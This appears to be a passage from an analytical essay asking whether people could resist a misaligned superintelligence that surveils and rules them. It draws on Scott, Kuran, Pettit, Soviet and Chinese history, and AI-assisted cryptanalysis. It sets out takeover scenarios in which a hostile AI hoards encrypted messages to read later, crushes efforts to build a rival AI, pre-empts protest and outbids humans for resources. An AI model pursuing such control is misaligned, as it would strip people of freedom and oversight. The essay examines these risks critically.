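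*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. A more specific reply appeared in the comments on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong. A controller can steer a chaotic system by repeatedly checking and correcting it, although it loses control once contact stops. Similarly, a shepherd can keep a flock in a field by turning back the sheep that stray, without being able to predict where each one will be in an hour.

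An overseer that can see where a man is on Friday does not need to predict it on Monday. It needs a forecast only when it must act in advance, for example because he could do something irreversible before it could reach him. Good sensors and a quick response would therefore compensate for much of the unpredictability that chaos causes.

### When people know they are being predicted

People also react to predictions. If an app forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers may crowd onto it and make the forecast wrong. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues studied predictions that change what they are meant to predict.

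A stubborn person can defeat any public forecast of her actions by resolving to do the opposite. If the overseer announces that she will go to market, she stays at home, so no announcement about her can be correct. But the overseer could write down its prediction without showing her. Worse, it could keep her at home by announcing that she was going out.

A forecast about a crowd can come true even if the crowd hears it. Suppose people are more willing to hide grain when they expect others to do so. If the overseer forecasts that *x* per cent of households will hide grain, 10 + 0.5*x* per cent do. A forecast of 40 per cent leads 30 per cent to hide it. If the overseer then forecasts 30 per cent, 25 per cent hide it, and repeated corrections bring the forecast towards 20 per cent, where it matches what people do. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this kind of updating converges when people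 react weakly enough to the forecast. An overseer that already knew how people would respond could announce 20 per cent at the start.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people believed it, which gives the overseer an advantage. In the earlier example with 200 inspections, a household gained by hiding rice only if more than 1,000 households did it. If everyone believed a forecast that almost nobody would hide rice, each household would be afraid to stand out and would pay. If they believed a forecast of mass evasion, they would feel safe enough to hide it. The overseer could publish whichever forecast suited it and still be right. People might eventually realise that it chose its forecasts for their effect, but a household that ignored the forecast would still have to guess what the others would do.

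People could make themselves less predictable by leaving decisions to chance. For example, a family taking grain out of its village could toss a coin each night to choose between two roads. An overseer with guards for only one road would catch the family about half the time, however intelligent it was, but an overseer with guards on both roads would not need to predict the family's choice.

The coordinator in Japan was also reacting to a prediction, because she worked slowly to keep her employer from expecting more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An overseer could compare her with similar workers who had no reason to hold back. If all of them had always worked slowly, the overseer could secretly vary the reward for finishing early and see whether anyone sped up. Workers who suspected an experiment would have to turn down the reward every time and trust their colleagues to do the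 same.

### False alarms

When plotters are rare, most of the people a test flags can be innocent. The same problem arose in the earlier example of naming anonymous accounts, where most identifications were wrong if only one account in a hundred had a match. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the overseer, or 80,000 out of 8 billion people. A test that flags 99 per cent of plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 79,200 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of the people flagged would be plotters.

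The overseer could give everyone it had flagged a second test of the same quality. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 8,000 innocent people would fail both, and about 91 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But different tests often make the same mistakes. A novelist researching poisons, for example, may look suspicious in both her search history and her conversations. If a tenth of the innocent people who failed the first test were bound to fail the second as well, about 807,000 would remain and only 9 per cent of the flags would be right.

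| Tests | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 79,200 | 8 million | 1% |
| Two independent tests | 78,408 | 8,000 | 91% |
| Two tests that share a tenth of their false alarms | 78,408 | 807,000 | 9% |

False alarms are a serious problem for a government that relies on human investigators. If each flag from the first test took an officer a week to check, 155,000 officers would need a full year. An overseer with AI investigators could check them all at once. At $100 each, the checks would cost about $800 million, and most could be done by watching people more closely without their noticing. The two tests would still miss about 1,600 plotters. To miss fewer, the overseer would have to set the tests to flag more people and pay for more checks. An overseer that did not care about harming innocent people could skip the checks and punish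 all 8 million people flagged.

These figures also offer little protection to people who work slowly, because slow work is common. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are deliberately holding back. The same test would flag 297 of them and, on average, fewer than one of the others. The employees can more reasonably hope that no test for slow work is so accurate, because a tired worker and a resentful one can look alike. A test that caught 80 per cent of those holding back and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest would flag 240 who were holding back and 140 who were not. A manager who had to justify each dismissal might hesitate to use that list, but the errors might not matter to one who only wanted everyone to work faster.

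### What encryption hides

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects the words while they travel across a network or sit on a disk, but not from a camera that can see the screen or software that copies the message before the phone encrypts it. It also does not usually hide who wrote to whom and when. If the threshers in Sedaka had exchanged encrypted messages the night before each walkout, the timing alone would have exposed them.

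Most encryption in everyday use also depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI is adding to what people know about such problems. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They told the US government about the weaknesses but are not publishing their methods.

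A hostile superintelligence that made such a discovery would have no reason to tell anyone. It could also store encrypted messages for years and read them once it found a weakness. Switching to stronger encryption would protect new messages but not the copies it had already collected.

AI has found flaws in newer methods too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw some good in the timing, because the world is now choosing its next generation of encryption and methods that survive attack by AI will deserve more trust. He made an exception for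 the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

The one-time pad, an old encryption method, does not depend on any hard problem. Two cousins who share a list of random numbers from 0 to 25 can shift each letter of a message forward by the next number on the list. An overseer that intercepts the letter Q learns nothing about the original letter, because every letter had the same chance of becoming Q. No amount of intelligence can break the code if the list is truly random, kept secret, as long as the message and never reused. The cousins could make the list with dice and paper, but they would have to roll the dice, write the message and read it where nothing could see them. Encryption can extend privacy over a distance only for people who already have some.

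### Principle and cost

No superintelligence could recover a conversation that left no record, predict a fair coin toss or break a properly used one-time pad. Chaos would also make some of people's future behaviour unpredictable, though nobody knows how much. The gaps in today's sensors and the shortage of investigators are only matters of cost, and an overseer that ran the world economy could probably afford to fix most of them. Researchers don't yet know whether any decoder could read a thought that a person never expressed, or whether the mathematical problems that ordinary encryption relies on are as hard to solve as they seem.

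Theoretical limits on prediction do little to protect everyday resistance. They would most help someone who acts once, without warning, on a plan made before the surveillance began. A family hiding rice has to carry two sacks into the barn, keep them there for months and eat the rice. Chaos might prevent an overseer from predicting in spring whether the family would do this, but by autumn a scale under the barn floor could detect the sacks.

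Deliberately slow work would be harder to expose, but the worker would have to hold back every day while a superintelligence watched her. It could keep changing the reward and compare her output over years.

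## Could people who are fully observed still put pressure on their ruler?

An overseer that discovered a worker was holding back would still have to decide whether to punish her, offer her something for working faster, or accept the loss. Human rulers have faced this decision whenever resistance was too widespread to overlook, and they did not always get their way.

### Resistance that rulers could see

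During the American Civil War, poor white farmers from the hill country deserted the Confederate army in great numbers, even though officers could identify them by calling the roll. They had little stake in slavery and resented laws that exempted many planters' sons from the draft. After food ran short in 1862, they also wanted to keep their families alive. Scott cites the historian Armstead Robinson's estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted or avoided conscription. People at home supported or at least tolerated the deserters, and the authorities could not stop the losses. Meanwhile, slaves deprived the Confederacy of food and revenue by working slowly, disobeying and running away.

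Scott calls the desertions decisive in the Confederate defeats at Antietam and in eastern Tennessee. The desertions did so much damage partly because a larger Union army was there to exploit them. A government at peace might have spent years rounding up the missing men.

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Hungary's communist government told farmers what to plant, how much to deliver and what price they would get. Whenever land changed hands, through inheritance or confiscation for example, some of it disappeared from the records. By 1954 about 1.3 million acres were missing, as much farmland as in one of the country's largest counties. Families hid sheep in wells and pigs under the bed, and forged birth certificates because people over 65 qualified for lower quotas. Local officials helped, since a smaller quota was easier to meet. By 1953 the state had sent more than a fifth of the village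 population to prison or internment camps, but deliveries kept falling, and 1954 was the worst year. The government then relaxed its demands, and later reforms legalised much of what farmers had been doing in secret.

Chinese villagers put similar pressure on their government for nearly two decades after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation. They under-reported their land and harvests, exaggerated how much grain they had lost to theft and damp, and spent hours they owed the collective on their own business. The leaders of village work teams had seen what happened when they met the government's targets, so they hid the real figures from the officials above them. By 1978 deliveries had stalled while the population grew, and the government could not invest more in industry without risking serious disorder. Many of the reforms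 that began that year simply legalised existing practices.

Neither government could see everything. Hungary's government knew that a county's worth of land was missing but could not recover it, and China's relied on figures that its own local officials had falsified. A superintelligence could have found the hidden pigs and understated harvests. But both governments would still have needed people to sow the fields the following spring. Better surveillance helps a government take food that people have already grown and hidden. If people respond by growing less, a government that needs the food has to force or pay them to grow more.

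Changes of leadership also helped. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors pressed Hungary's leaders to ease off. Mao died in 1976, two years before China's reforms. Chinese villagers had been resisting for well over a decade before his death, so pressure from below was evidently not enough while he lived. Scott may therefore give the peasants too much credit, although their resistance had made the old policy harder for new leaders to sustain.

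### What Stalin did differently

The Soviet government responded to this kind of pressure in opposite ways within ten years. By 1921 Lenin's government had failed to defeat the peasants' resistance, and it gave way by allowing private trade in grain. By 1929–30 peasants were again hiding their grain, selling it privately or destroying it, and the state could not get as much as it wanted. This time Stalin forced them onto collective farms. He sent party workers from the cities to take charge, and the party replaced many who sided with the peasants. The state seized grain even where this left villages without enough to eat, and one official said that "it took a famine to show them who is master here."

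Lenin and Stalin both knew that peasants were withholding grain, so knowledge does not explain why Lenin gave way and Stalin did not. Stalin was willing to ruin the countryside as long as the state got its share. Suppose that a district grows 100 tonnes of grain and gives the state 15. The state then takes over the farms, output falls to 80 tonnes, and it seizes 30. The district has 50 tonnes to live on instead of 85, and people starve, but the state has twice as much grain. The figures are invented, but Scott describes the same pattern, in which production was ruined and the state controlled more of what remained.

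Hungary's government was brutal too, so willingness to punish people does not fully explain the difference either. But Hungary's rulers depended on a foreign power that wanted them to stop, and the Confederacy had an enemy army on its territory. Stalin had neither problem in 1930, so he could wait while the famine wore down resistance.

Even Stalin needed most of the peasants to stay alive and farm, and their later shirking on the collective farms kept Soviet agriculture weak. The shirking would not have hurt a ruler who didn't need their harvest.

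### A ruler that needs nobody

A ruler whose subjects refuse to cooperate can put up with the refusal, crush it or give way, and will tend to choose the option with the smallest loss. The table gives made-up losses for each option, as the ruler would judge them.

| Ruler | Putting up with refusal | Crushing it | Giving way | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government that needs the harvest | 100 | 80 | 40 | Give way |
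| The same government, if it does not mind a famine | 100 | 30 | 40 | Crush it |
| An overseer that needs nothing from people | 0 | 1 | 40 | Put up with it |
| The same overseer, if people are building a rival AI | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Crush it |

People have leverage only in the first row. The overseer in the third row would lose nothing if everyone on Earth stopped working, so people would gain no influence by refusing to work, even if they could hide their refusal perfectly. In the last row, people do threaten something the overseer cares about, but it can stop them with little effort and doesn't need to spare them for their future labor.

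*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how human governments could stop needing people without any AI seizing power. It argues that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Governments had reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, so he cannot treat them or their families too badly. If AI replaced workers, officials and soldiers, these reasons to treat people well would weaken. Competition would push governments and companies to make the change anyway, since those that kept relying on people would fall behind.

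Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a government's financial independence. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. No state has yet been able to do without people altogether, so there is no direct historical evidence of what would happen if one could.

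Soldiers may be the most important group for a ruler to replace with machines. The Confederacy could not fight without the men who went home to feed their families, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would not face such desertions. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and suppress it early, which would weaken the threat of revolution that has restrained rulers in the past.

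Governments might respond to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would reverse the leverage between citizens and the state. The government would no longer depend on its citizens to pay taxes, and they would have to worry about whether it would keep paying them.

People would lose this leverage gradually. An AI that had taken power but still relied on people to run power stations, mine metals or repair its machines could not ignore their strikes. They would have the most leverage at the start, when they might know least about what the AI intended, and would lose some with each job it learned to do. A strike could also give it a reason to replace the strikers sooner.

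People might keep one other kind of leverage if the overseer valued their survival for its own sake, as some writers think a misaligned AI might. A hunger strike would then threaten something it cared about. But governments have often force-fed hunger strikers, and an overseer with better medicine could probably do so more reliably. It might also care about humanity's survival but not much about any particular person's, in which case a hunger strike by a few thousand people would not change its behavior.

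### Why totalitarian governments have ended

People who could not bargain with such an overseer might hope to outlast it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) lists three things that have brought down totalitarian governments. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Popular resistance or rival political groups can undermine a regime from within. The third is succession, because a harsh ruler eventually dies or steps down, and the next one may be milder or weaker. The Soviet Union collapsed only a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

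The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession matters most to whether totalitarian regimes last. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. In his own summary, Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he describes a dilemma. To last, totalitarian rulers need successors who still believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, they also have to let future leaders learn from those countries or they will fall behind. What the future leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan regards moves towards one as the great political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem as the great technological danger.

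Clare argues that AI could remove all three causes of collapse. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into obedience. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could stop resistance movements before they became dangerous. A dictator could also put an AI in charge of the army and police and direct it to pursue his goals after his death, with error correction to stop those goals from drifting.

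80,000 Hours puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent, but says the underlying figures are very uncertain. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Neither figure can be used to estimate how long a misaligned superintelligence would rule, because both concern human regimes that must first take power and then entrench themselves. 80,000 Hours' estimate is also low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist. An overseer that already ruled everyone would have got past that resistance and, unlike a human ruler, would not age.

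A superintelligent ruler might still change. It could revise its own goals, or copies of it in different places could develop different goals and come into conflict. If two systems competed for human help, people might regain some leverage, as long as they had something useful to offer. People could do little to cause such a split, though, and a war between the systems might be more dangerous for them than rule by either one.

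### Rules that nobody can break

An overseer might also prevent disobedience without punishing anyone. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, contrasts law, which tells people what to do and penalises those who refuse, with what he calls pre-emptive governance, which removes the option of refusing. His example is Horizons, a virtual world run by Meta. The company could have banned groping other users' avatars and punished those who broke the rule. Instead, it put an invisible boundary around each avatar so that nobody could get close enough to grope it.

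Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where most people spend most of their lives online and software controls everything they can do there. The software does not carry out thefts or deliver messages that break the rules. The city therefore needs neither police nor a sense of duty among its citizens, and its designers do not have to tell people the rules.

Lazar argues that people lose something valuable under such a system. Law has to be public, because people cannot follow rules they have never heard of, and it has to leave them able to disobey. These features also protect people from bad rulers, though nobody designed them for that purpose, and Lazar calls this an "accidental virtue". He compares it to health insurance. As long as nobody can predict who will fall ill, the lucky subsidise the unlucky. If genetic tests could identify the lucky, they could buy cheaper cover among themselves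 and the subsidy would end. Colonial rulers' ignorance gave their subjects room to resist by a similar accident, and a ruler with better tools would have to preserve that room on purpose.

In a village, an overseer might supply harvesting machines that weighed the grain as they cut it and carried a tenth straight to the state's store. The household would never hold the grain it owed, so it could not under-declare its harvest. The overseer could also set different rules for each household without announcing them. Tax rises in French West Africa provoked protests partly because they affected everyone in a district at once. People who did not know they shared a grievance would find it harder to protest together.

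Lazar presents Pre-Emptopolis as a thought experiment and doubts that existing technology or its likely extensions could achieve it. Software has flaws that hackers can exploit, and people can climb physical walls or dig under them. He also thinks the occasional hacker who slips through would do little to free everyone else. A superintelligence would probably leave fewer flaws for people to find.

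A refusal to act is harder to prevent by design. The harvesting machine can stop a family from hiding grain, but no machine can make them want to plant it. An overseer would need threats or rewards to get people to work, and they could still refuse. If it did not need their work, it would have no reason to make them do it. It could ignore harmless refusals and still block any acts that threatened it.

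### Left alone

The third row of the table suggests a gentler future than rule like Stalin's. An overseer that lost nothing when people disobeyed might let them farm, worship and trade as they liked, and let them mock it, much as colonial overseers let women in the cotton fields sing rude songs about them.

Better surveillance could even make the overseer more permissive. An overseer that knew what everyone in the woods was doing would not need a law as broad as Parliament's ban on disguises. If it was also confident it could stop a plot at the last moment, it could let people study chemistry, hold political meetings and perhaps build computers, and step in only if someone came close to making a dangerous weapon or a rival AI.

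People would still not be safe if the overseer were indifferent to what they did. In the worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford what they need to live. A family could lose its rice field because the overseer wanted the land for a power station, and the family would have no harvest or vote to bargain with.

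People would be most likely to keep their freedom in activities that did not harm the overseer and used nothing it valued, and only as long as its plans did not change.

### Freedom at another's mercy

Philosophers disagree about whether people in this position are free. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defends the ancient Roman idea that a free person is not subject to another's will. On a rival view, which Pettit attributes to Isaiah Berlin, I am free if every door in front of me is open. Pettit asks us to imagine a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he never does, I go through only because he lets me. Pettit calls this domination and thinks it makes me unfree even if the doorkeeper is kind.

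By this standard, an overseer that left everyone alone would still dominate them all. Whether colonial subjects were any better off depends on what protected them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that people can dominate others only if they know about their power, because someone who does not realise they have the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to do so. His point concerns ignorance of one's own means, but it extends naturally to a tax collector who knows he has soldiers but does not know about the rice. He cannot decide to let the family keep two sacks he has never heard of, so until he finds them, the family has the rice without his permission.

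People with leverage were also less at their ruler's mercy. Pettit allows that social pressure, such as the prospect of being shunned, can restrain the powerful where the law does not. The Malaysian government's fear of losing rural votes similarly kept officials from enforcing the tithe at will against villagers who evaded it.

The women in the cotton fields had neither protection when their overseers understood the songs. The overseers could have stopped the singing at any time, and an indifferent superintelligence would leave people the same kind of freedom. Only part of colonial subjects' freedom depended on their rulers' goodwill, and only that part resembles what people would have under a superintelligence that saw everything and needed nobody.

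Pettit would still not call colonial subjects free. He thinks free people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a farmer who had to bow to the tax collector could not do that. Hiding grain gave farmers a little independence in a life that others largely controlled.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that computers in control might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that citizens can check a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it were certain never to want to harm us, our safety would depend entirely on what it wanted.

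In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument applies equally to an all-powerful God, who could also interfere with us at will and whom we could not overthrow. The argument therefore implies that we should hope God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God does exist must reject one of its steps. This objection will trouble religious readers more than others. It also offers little comfort about a misaligned overseer, since people who hope that God exists usually have a morally perfect God in mind.

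Other philosophers reject Pettit's standard because it counts even very unlikely interference. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes one such view, that people are unfree in proportion to how likely someone is to interfere with them, and argues against it. Lazar prefers to think in terms of risk, partly because he believes nobody could remove every possibility of domination.

The two standards can rank the same situations differently. Suppose that households hide rice, and each year inspectors find and seize the rice of a random 5 per cent of them. Over fifty years, a household has a 92 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Suppose instead that an overseer can see all the rice and lets the households keep it, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently changing this policy. The chance of that happening within fifty years is only about 5 per cent. The households are much freer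 under the overseer if freedom is judged by risk over fifty years, but less free by Pettit's standard, because the overseer could take all their rice at any time.

The comparison by risk also depends on how long the overseer rules. Over a thousand years, the chance that it changes its policy rises to 63 per cent. If it did, all 10,000 households would lose their rice together and permanently, whereas the inspectors leave 9,500 untouched in any given year. A household that fears inspectors can also hide its rice better, or encourage its neighbours to hide rice so that the inspectors have more homes to search. Under the overseer, households could do little to improve their chances except try to please it, which Sparrow thinks people would have good reason to do.

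## What happens to people who have no unobserved place to speak?

People who can only hope to please their overseer have to be careful about what they say as well as what they do. Slaves and colonial subjects were careful too, but only for part of the day. In *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, an interview with the French journal Vacarme (2008), Scott told the story of Nate Shaw, a Black sharecropper in the American South who needed a loan from his landlord. Shaw bowed and scraped until he got it, then went home to his family, delighted at having tricked a white man. Anyone who saw only the meeting might have concluded that he accepted his place. If the landlord had been able to listen in at home, Shaw would have had to keep pretending there.

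### Religion out of the master's hearing

In a passage that Cochrane quotes in *The Arts of Resistance*, Scott wrote that people spoke most freely in places their rulers could barely watch, among trusted people who lived under the same kind of domination. Slaves in the American South met both conditions when they held their own religious services.

In services that their masters controlled, slaves had to sit still and keep quiet. Conservative preachers stressed meekness and turning the other cheek. Dissident Voice (2022), summarising Scott's book, describes how slaves met secretly in woods, gullies and ravines. When they met in their quarters at night, they hung up quilts and rags to muffle the sound, then knelt in a circle and whispered while someone kept watch. In their own worship they could dance, shout and clap. They preferred the story of Moses leading the Israelites out of Egypt, and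 took the promised land of Canaan to mean freedom in the northern states. Some slaves walked out when a preacher urged them to be meek.

These meetings helped people trust their own judgement. Scott cites the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often doubted their own view of a line's length after enough others had described it differently. With even a little support, they usually stuck to what they saw. The comparison is loose, because nobody in the experiments had a master to fear. But a slave who kept hearing that God wanted him to obey could find out at a secret meeting that others doubted it too.

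People also worked out together what they considered unfair. A complaint would spread if others recognised it from their own lives, while one man's private grudge might get little response. Out of the master's hearing, they could also briefly stop pretending to respect him, even if this did him no harm. After her master had left the kitchen, an enslaved cook told a white governess from New England, whom she trusted, that she longed to see white people shot down like wolves.

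How much slaves said depended on who was listening. They were most open with their immediate family, then with close friends, other slaves of the same master, and other Black people. They were usually more guarded with white people who had no direct authority over them, and most guarded with a harsh master. An overseer that heard everything and punished disrespect would have the same effect as a harsh master listening to every conversation.

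Rulers knew that unobserved meetings could be dangerous. Dissident Voice's *In the Crevices Between Submission and Revolution* mentions rules against five or more slaves gathering without a white observer. Rulers also planted informers and assembled workforces whose members spoke different languages.

Private talk could give public words a second meaning. At the start of the Civil War, the authorities in Georgetown, South Carolina, arrested slaves for singing a hymn that included the line "We'll soon be free". At another time, a master might have taken it for a song about heaven. This ambiguity protects singers only while their ruler is unsure what they mean, and an overseer that had heard them discuss the hymn beforehand would know what they meant.

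People also used private talk to prepare for open defiance. Under martial law in Poland in the early 1980s, opponents of the government in Łódź agreed to take a walk during the official television news each day, wearing their hats backwards. Much of the town soon joined them. When the authorities changed the curfew to make the walk illegal, many residents turned their televisions towards the window and blared the news into the empty streets. The security forces could see and hear these protests, but someone had to suggest the walk first, and a government that overheard the suggestion could have changed the curfew before anyone went out.

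### Scott's exception

Some Marxists have argued that subordinate people obey because they have absorbed their rulers' ideas. Scott distinguished a "thick" version of this theory, in which people believe that their subordination is right, from a "thin" version, in which they merely think it is natural and inevitable. He rejected both as general accounts of slavery, serfdom and untouchability. He told Vacarme that people curse the weather although they cannot change it, so they can see something as inevitable without accepting it. An untouchable who has never known a world without caste can still imagine one in which Brahmins are at the bottom, or one with no castes. Scott also pointed out that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

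He even thought that harsh rule made people less likely to believe in it, because someone who obeys to avoid a whipping needs no other reason to obey. On this view, a gentle overseer would be more likely than a brutal one to win people over.

But Scott allowed for exceptions under "limited and stringent conditions", in a passage of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* that Steven Lukes quotes in *Power* (2005). People may come to accept their position if they expect to rise out of it, as the young do in a society where power comes with age, or if their rulers have promised to free them in return for good service. The third exception is the "total abolition of any social realm of relative discursive freedom", which leaves people nowhere to talk even fairly freely. Scott's examples were "a few penal institutions, thought-reform camps, and psychiatric wards". Dissident Voice describes people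 in this position as completely cut off from each other, closely watched and unable to talk things over.

Scott wrote that the conditions of a thought-reform camp did not apply to any of the large-scale systems he studied. No planter, for example, could listen in on every cabin every night. A surveillance system that could record every conversation on Earth might be able to create those conditions for everyone.

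Recording people would not by itself stop them from sharing complaints. Two neighbours can still complain to each other within an overseer's hearing if nothing happens to them afterwards, as women in the Mozambican cotton fields did in song. They could not plan anything in secret, but each would know that the other agreed. Whether people could still talk freely would depend on how the overseer used what it heard and on what people feared it might do.

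Fear can outlast the danger. Scott kept sheep, and he noticed that after a few shocks from an electric fence they avoided it, even when he accidentally left the power off for days. He thought people were different because they keep testing the limits. If an overseer were consistent, people could learn from small experiments what they were allowed to say. If it punished rarely and never explained why, they would have more reason to say nothing.

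Scott's examples may also understate the effect of lifelong observation. Someone who enters a thought-reform camp as an adult already has opinions and remembers speaking freely. A child born under total surveillance would have neither, though Scott's point about the untouchable suggests that the child could still imagine a different life.

### Can pretending turn into belief?

Lukes, a political and social theorist, thinks Scott underrates how far power can shape what people want and believe. When Scott has no evidence of what people said in private, he interprets their obedience as a tactic. Lukes objects that this assumes what Scott needs to show. Scott's evidence also comes mainly from societies where coercion was obvious and people had some places to talk freely, which is where we would least expect rulers to have persuaded anyone.

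Scott considered and rejected the idea that people who pretend for long enough come to believe what they are pretending. Lukes holds that the same person can both pretend and believe. Poor villagers in Sedaka, for example, flattered rich farmers insincerely, yet rarely asked why the rich should own so much land.

Lukes takes one of his strongest examples from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey of widows and widowers in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5 per cent of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people in the women's position learn to accept deprivation until they overlook it.

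Caution might explain part of the difference, because a widow who depended on relatives might not complain to a stranger. Scott told Vacarme that we can conclude people agree with their rulers only if they also say so out of the rulers' sight. In Bengal, a researcher could in principle have listened to the widows talking among themselves. Under total observation, people would have no private talk to compare with their public answers, so it would be very hard to tell acceptance from caution without reading their thoughts.

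Lukes also draws on John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1869 that men wanted women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience. In Mill's account, girls learned from their earliest years to admire submission, and a wife then depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure. A superintelligence that ran the schools and supplied people's food could use the same methods. The philosopher Jon Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects resigned, because he thought the attempt would prevent it. Lukes sees no reason why rulers could not succeed, though he agrees that any claim that they have done so needs evidence.

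His examples show that people can adapt to mistreatment, but not how many do. They do little to weaken Scott's argument about slavery, since slaves had secret places to talk and obvious reasons for anger. They are more worrying when combined with Scott's own exception. If people are most likely to accept their position when they depend on their ruler and cannot compare grievances, an overseer could make acceptance much more common by providing for everyone and discouraging complaints.

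### Waiting for someone else to speak

People can also seem content without having changed their minds at all. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one you would express in a secret ballot. In Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the value to a person of taking a public position is

*V* = *R* + *N*.

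*R* is the effect of a stated position on the person's reputation, including any rewards and punishments. It rises with the number of people who take the same side. *N* is the value of being honest, which falls as the stated position moves further from what the person really thinks. Kuran leaves out the chance of changing the government, because one person's statement hardly affects that chance.

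Suppose a woman privately opposes the government. While nearly everyone praises it, praise is worth 10 to her reputation and criticism is worth 2. Lying subtracts 5 from the value of praise, which leaves 5, so she praises the government. Later, more people criticise it, and the rewards shift to 6 for praise and 4 for criticism. Praise is now worth only 1 after the same subtraction, so she speaks out, although her opinion has not changed.

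People speak up at different points because some hate lying more than others or have less to lose. Suppose ten villagers all oppose a new tax but say nothing. The two boldest would each object in public if one other person had already done so. The next would need two others to go first, the next three, and so on up to the most timid, who would need all nine. Nobody starts, and each may mistake the others' silence for support of the tax. But if one of the boldest loses her temper and objects, the other joins her. Two objectors are enough for the third villager, and soon all ten are objecting.

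A private conversation could start the same chain. The two boldest might discover at the well that each was waiting for the other, and agree to object together. An overseer that listened at the well would hear the plan. If it also knew what each villager was waiting for, it could keep the protest from spreading by quietly exempting only the third villager from the tax in return for silence. The two boldest would still object, but the protest would stop there because the next villager would join only after three others had.

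Human governments have often lacked this kind of information. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, still privately expected the Shah to survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that before 1989 East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communist rule so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

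Scott's slaves and peasants knew more about each other than Kuran's villagers do, because they shared their grievances with people they trusted. But someone who knows what a few friends think still doesn't know what people in the next town think. Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition to Hitler and replied, "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" If total surveillance made people afraid to talk even to friends, they would know as little about each other as Kuran's villagers do.

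People can sometimes find out that others share their opposition without meeting in secret. Scott told Vacarme that during the 2007 protests in Burma, many people were too frightened to march with the Buddhist monks. The monks asked them to come out at eight o'clock and pray in front of their own doors instead. Each person could then see hundreds of neighbours doing the same, even though the authorities could watch too, and thousands later joined the marches. But the military government had about 3,000 soldiers who were prepared to shoot monks and unarmed marchers, and the movement failed.

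Kuran's model takes people's private opinions as fixed. If Lukes is right that power can change them, open opposition is less likely to return after a long silence than the model implies. The ten villagers can all start objecting at any time because they still oppose the tax, but their grandchildren, who have never heard anyone criticise it, might not oppose it.

### Informers and trust in East Germany

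The best measurements of what surveillance does to people's relationships come from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, relied on a large network of informers. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) examined whether places that had more informers were still different after reunification. A simple comparison could be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state.

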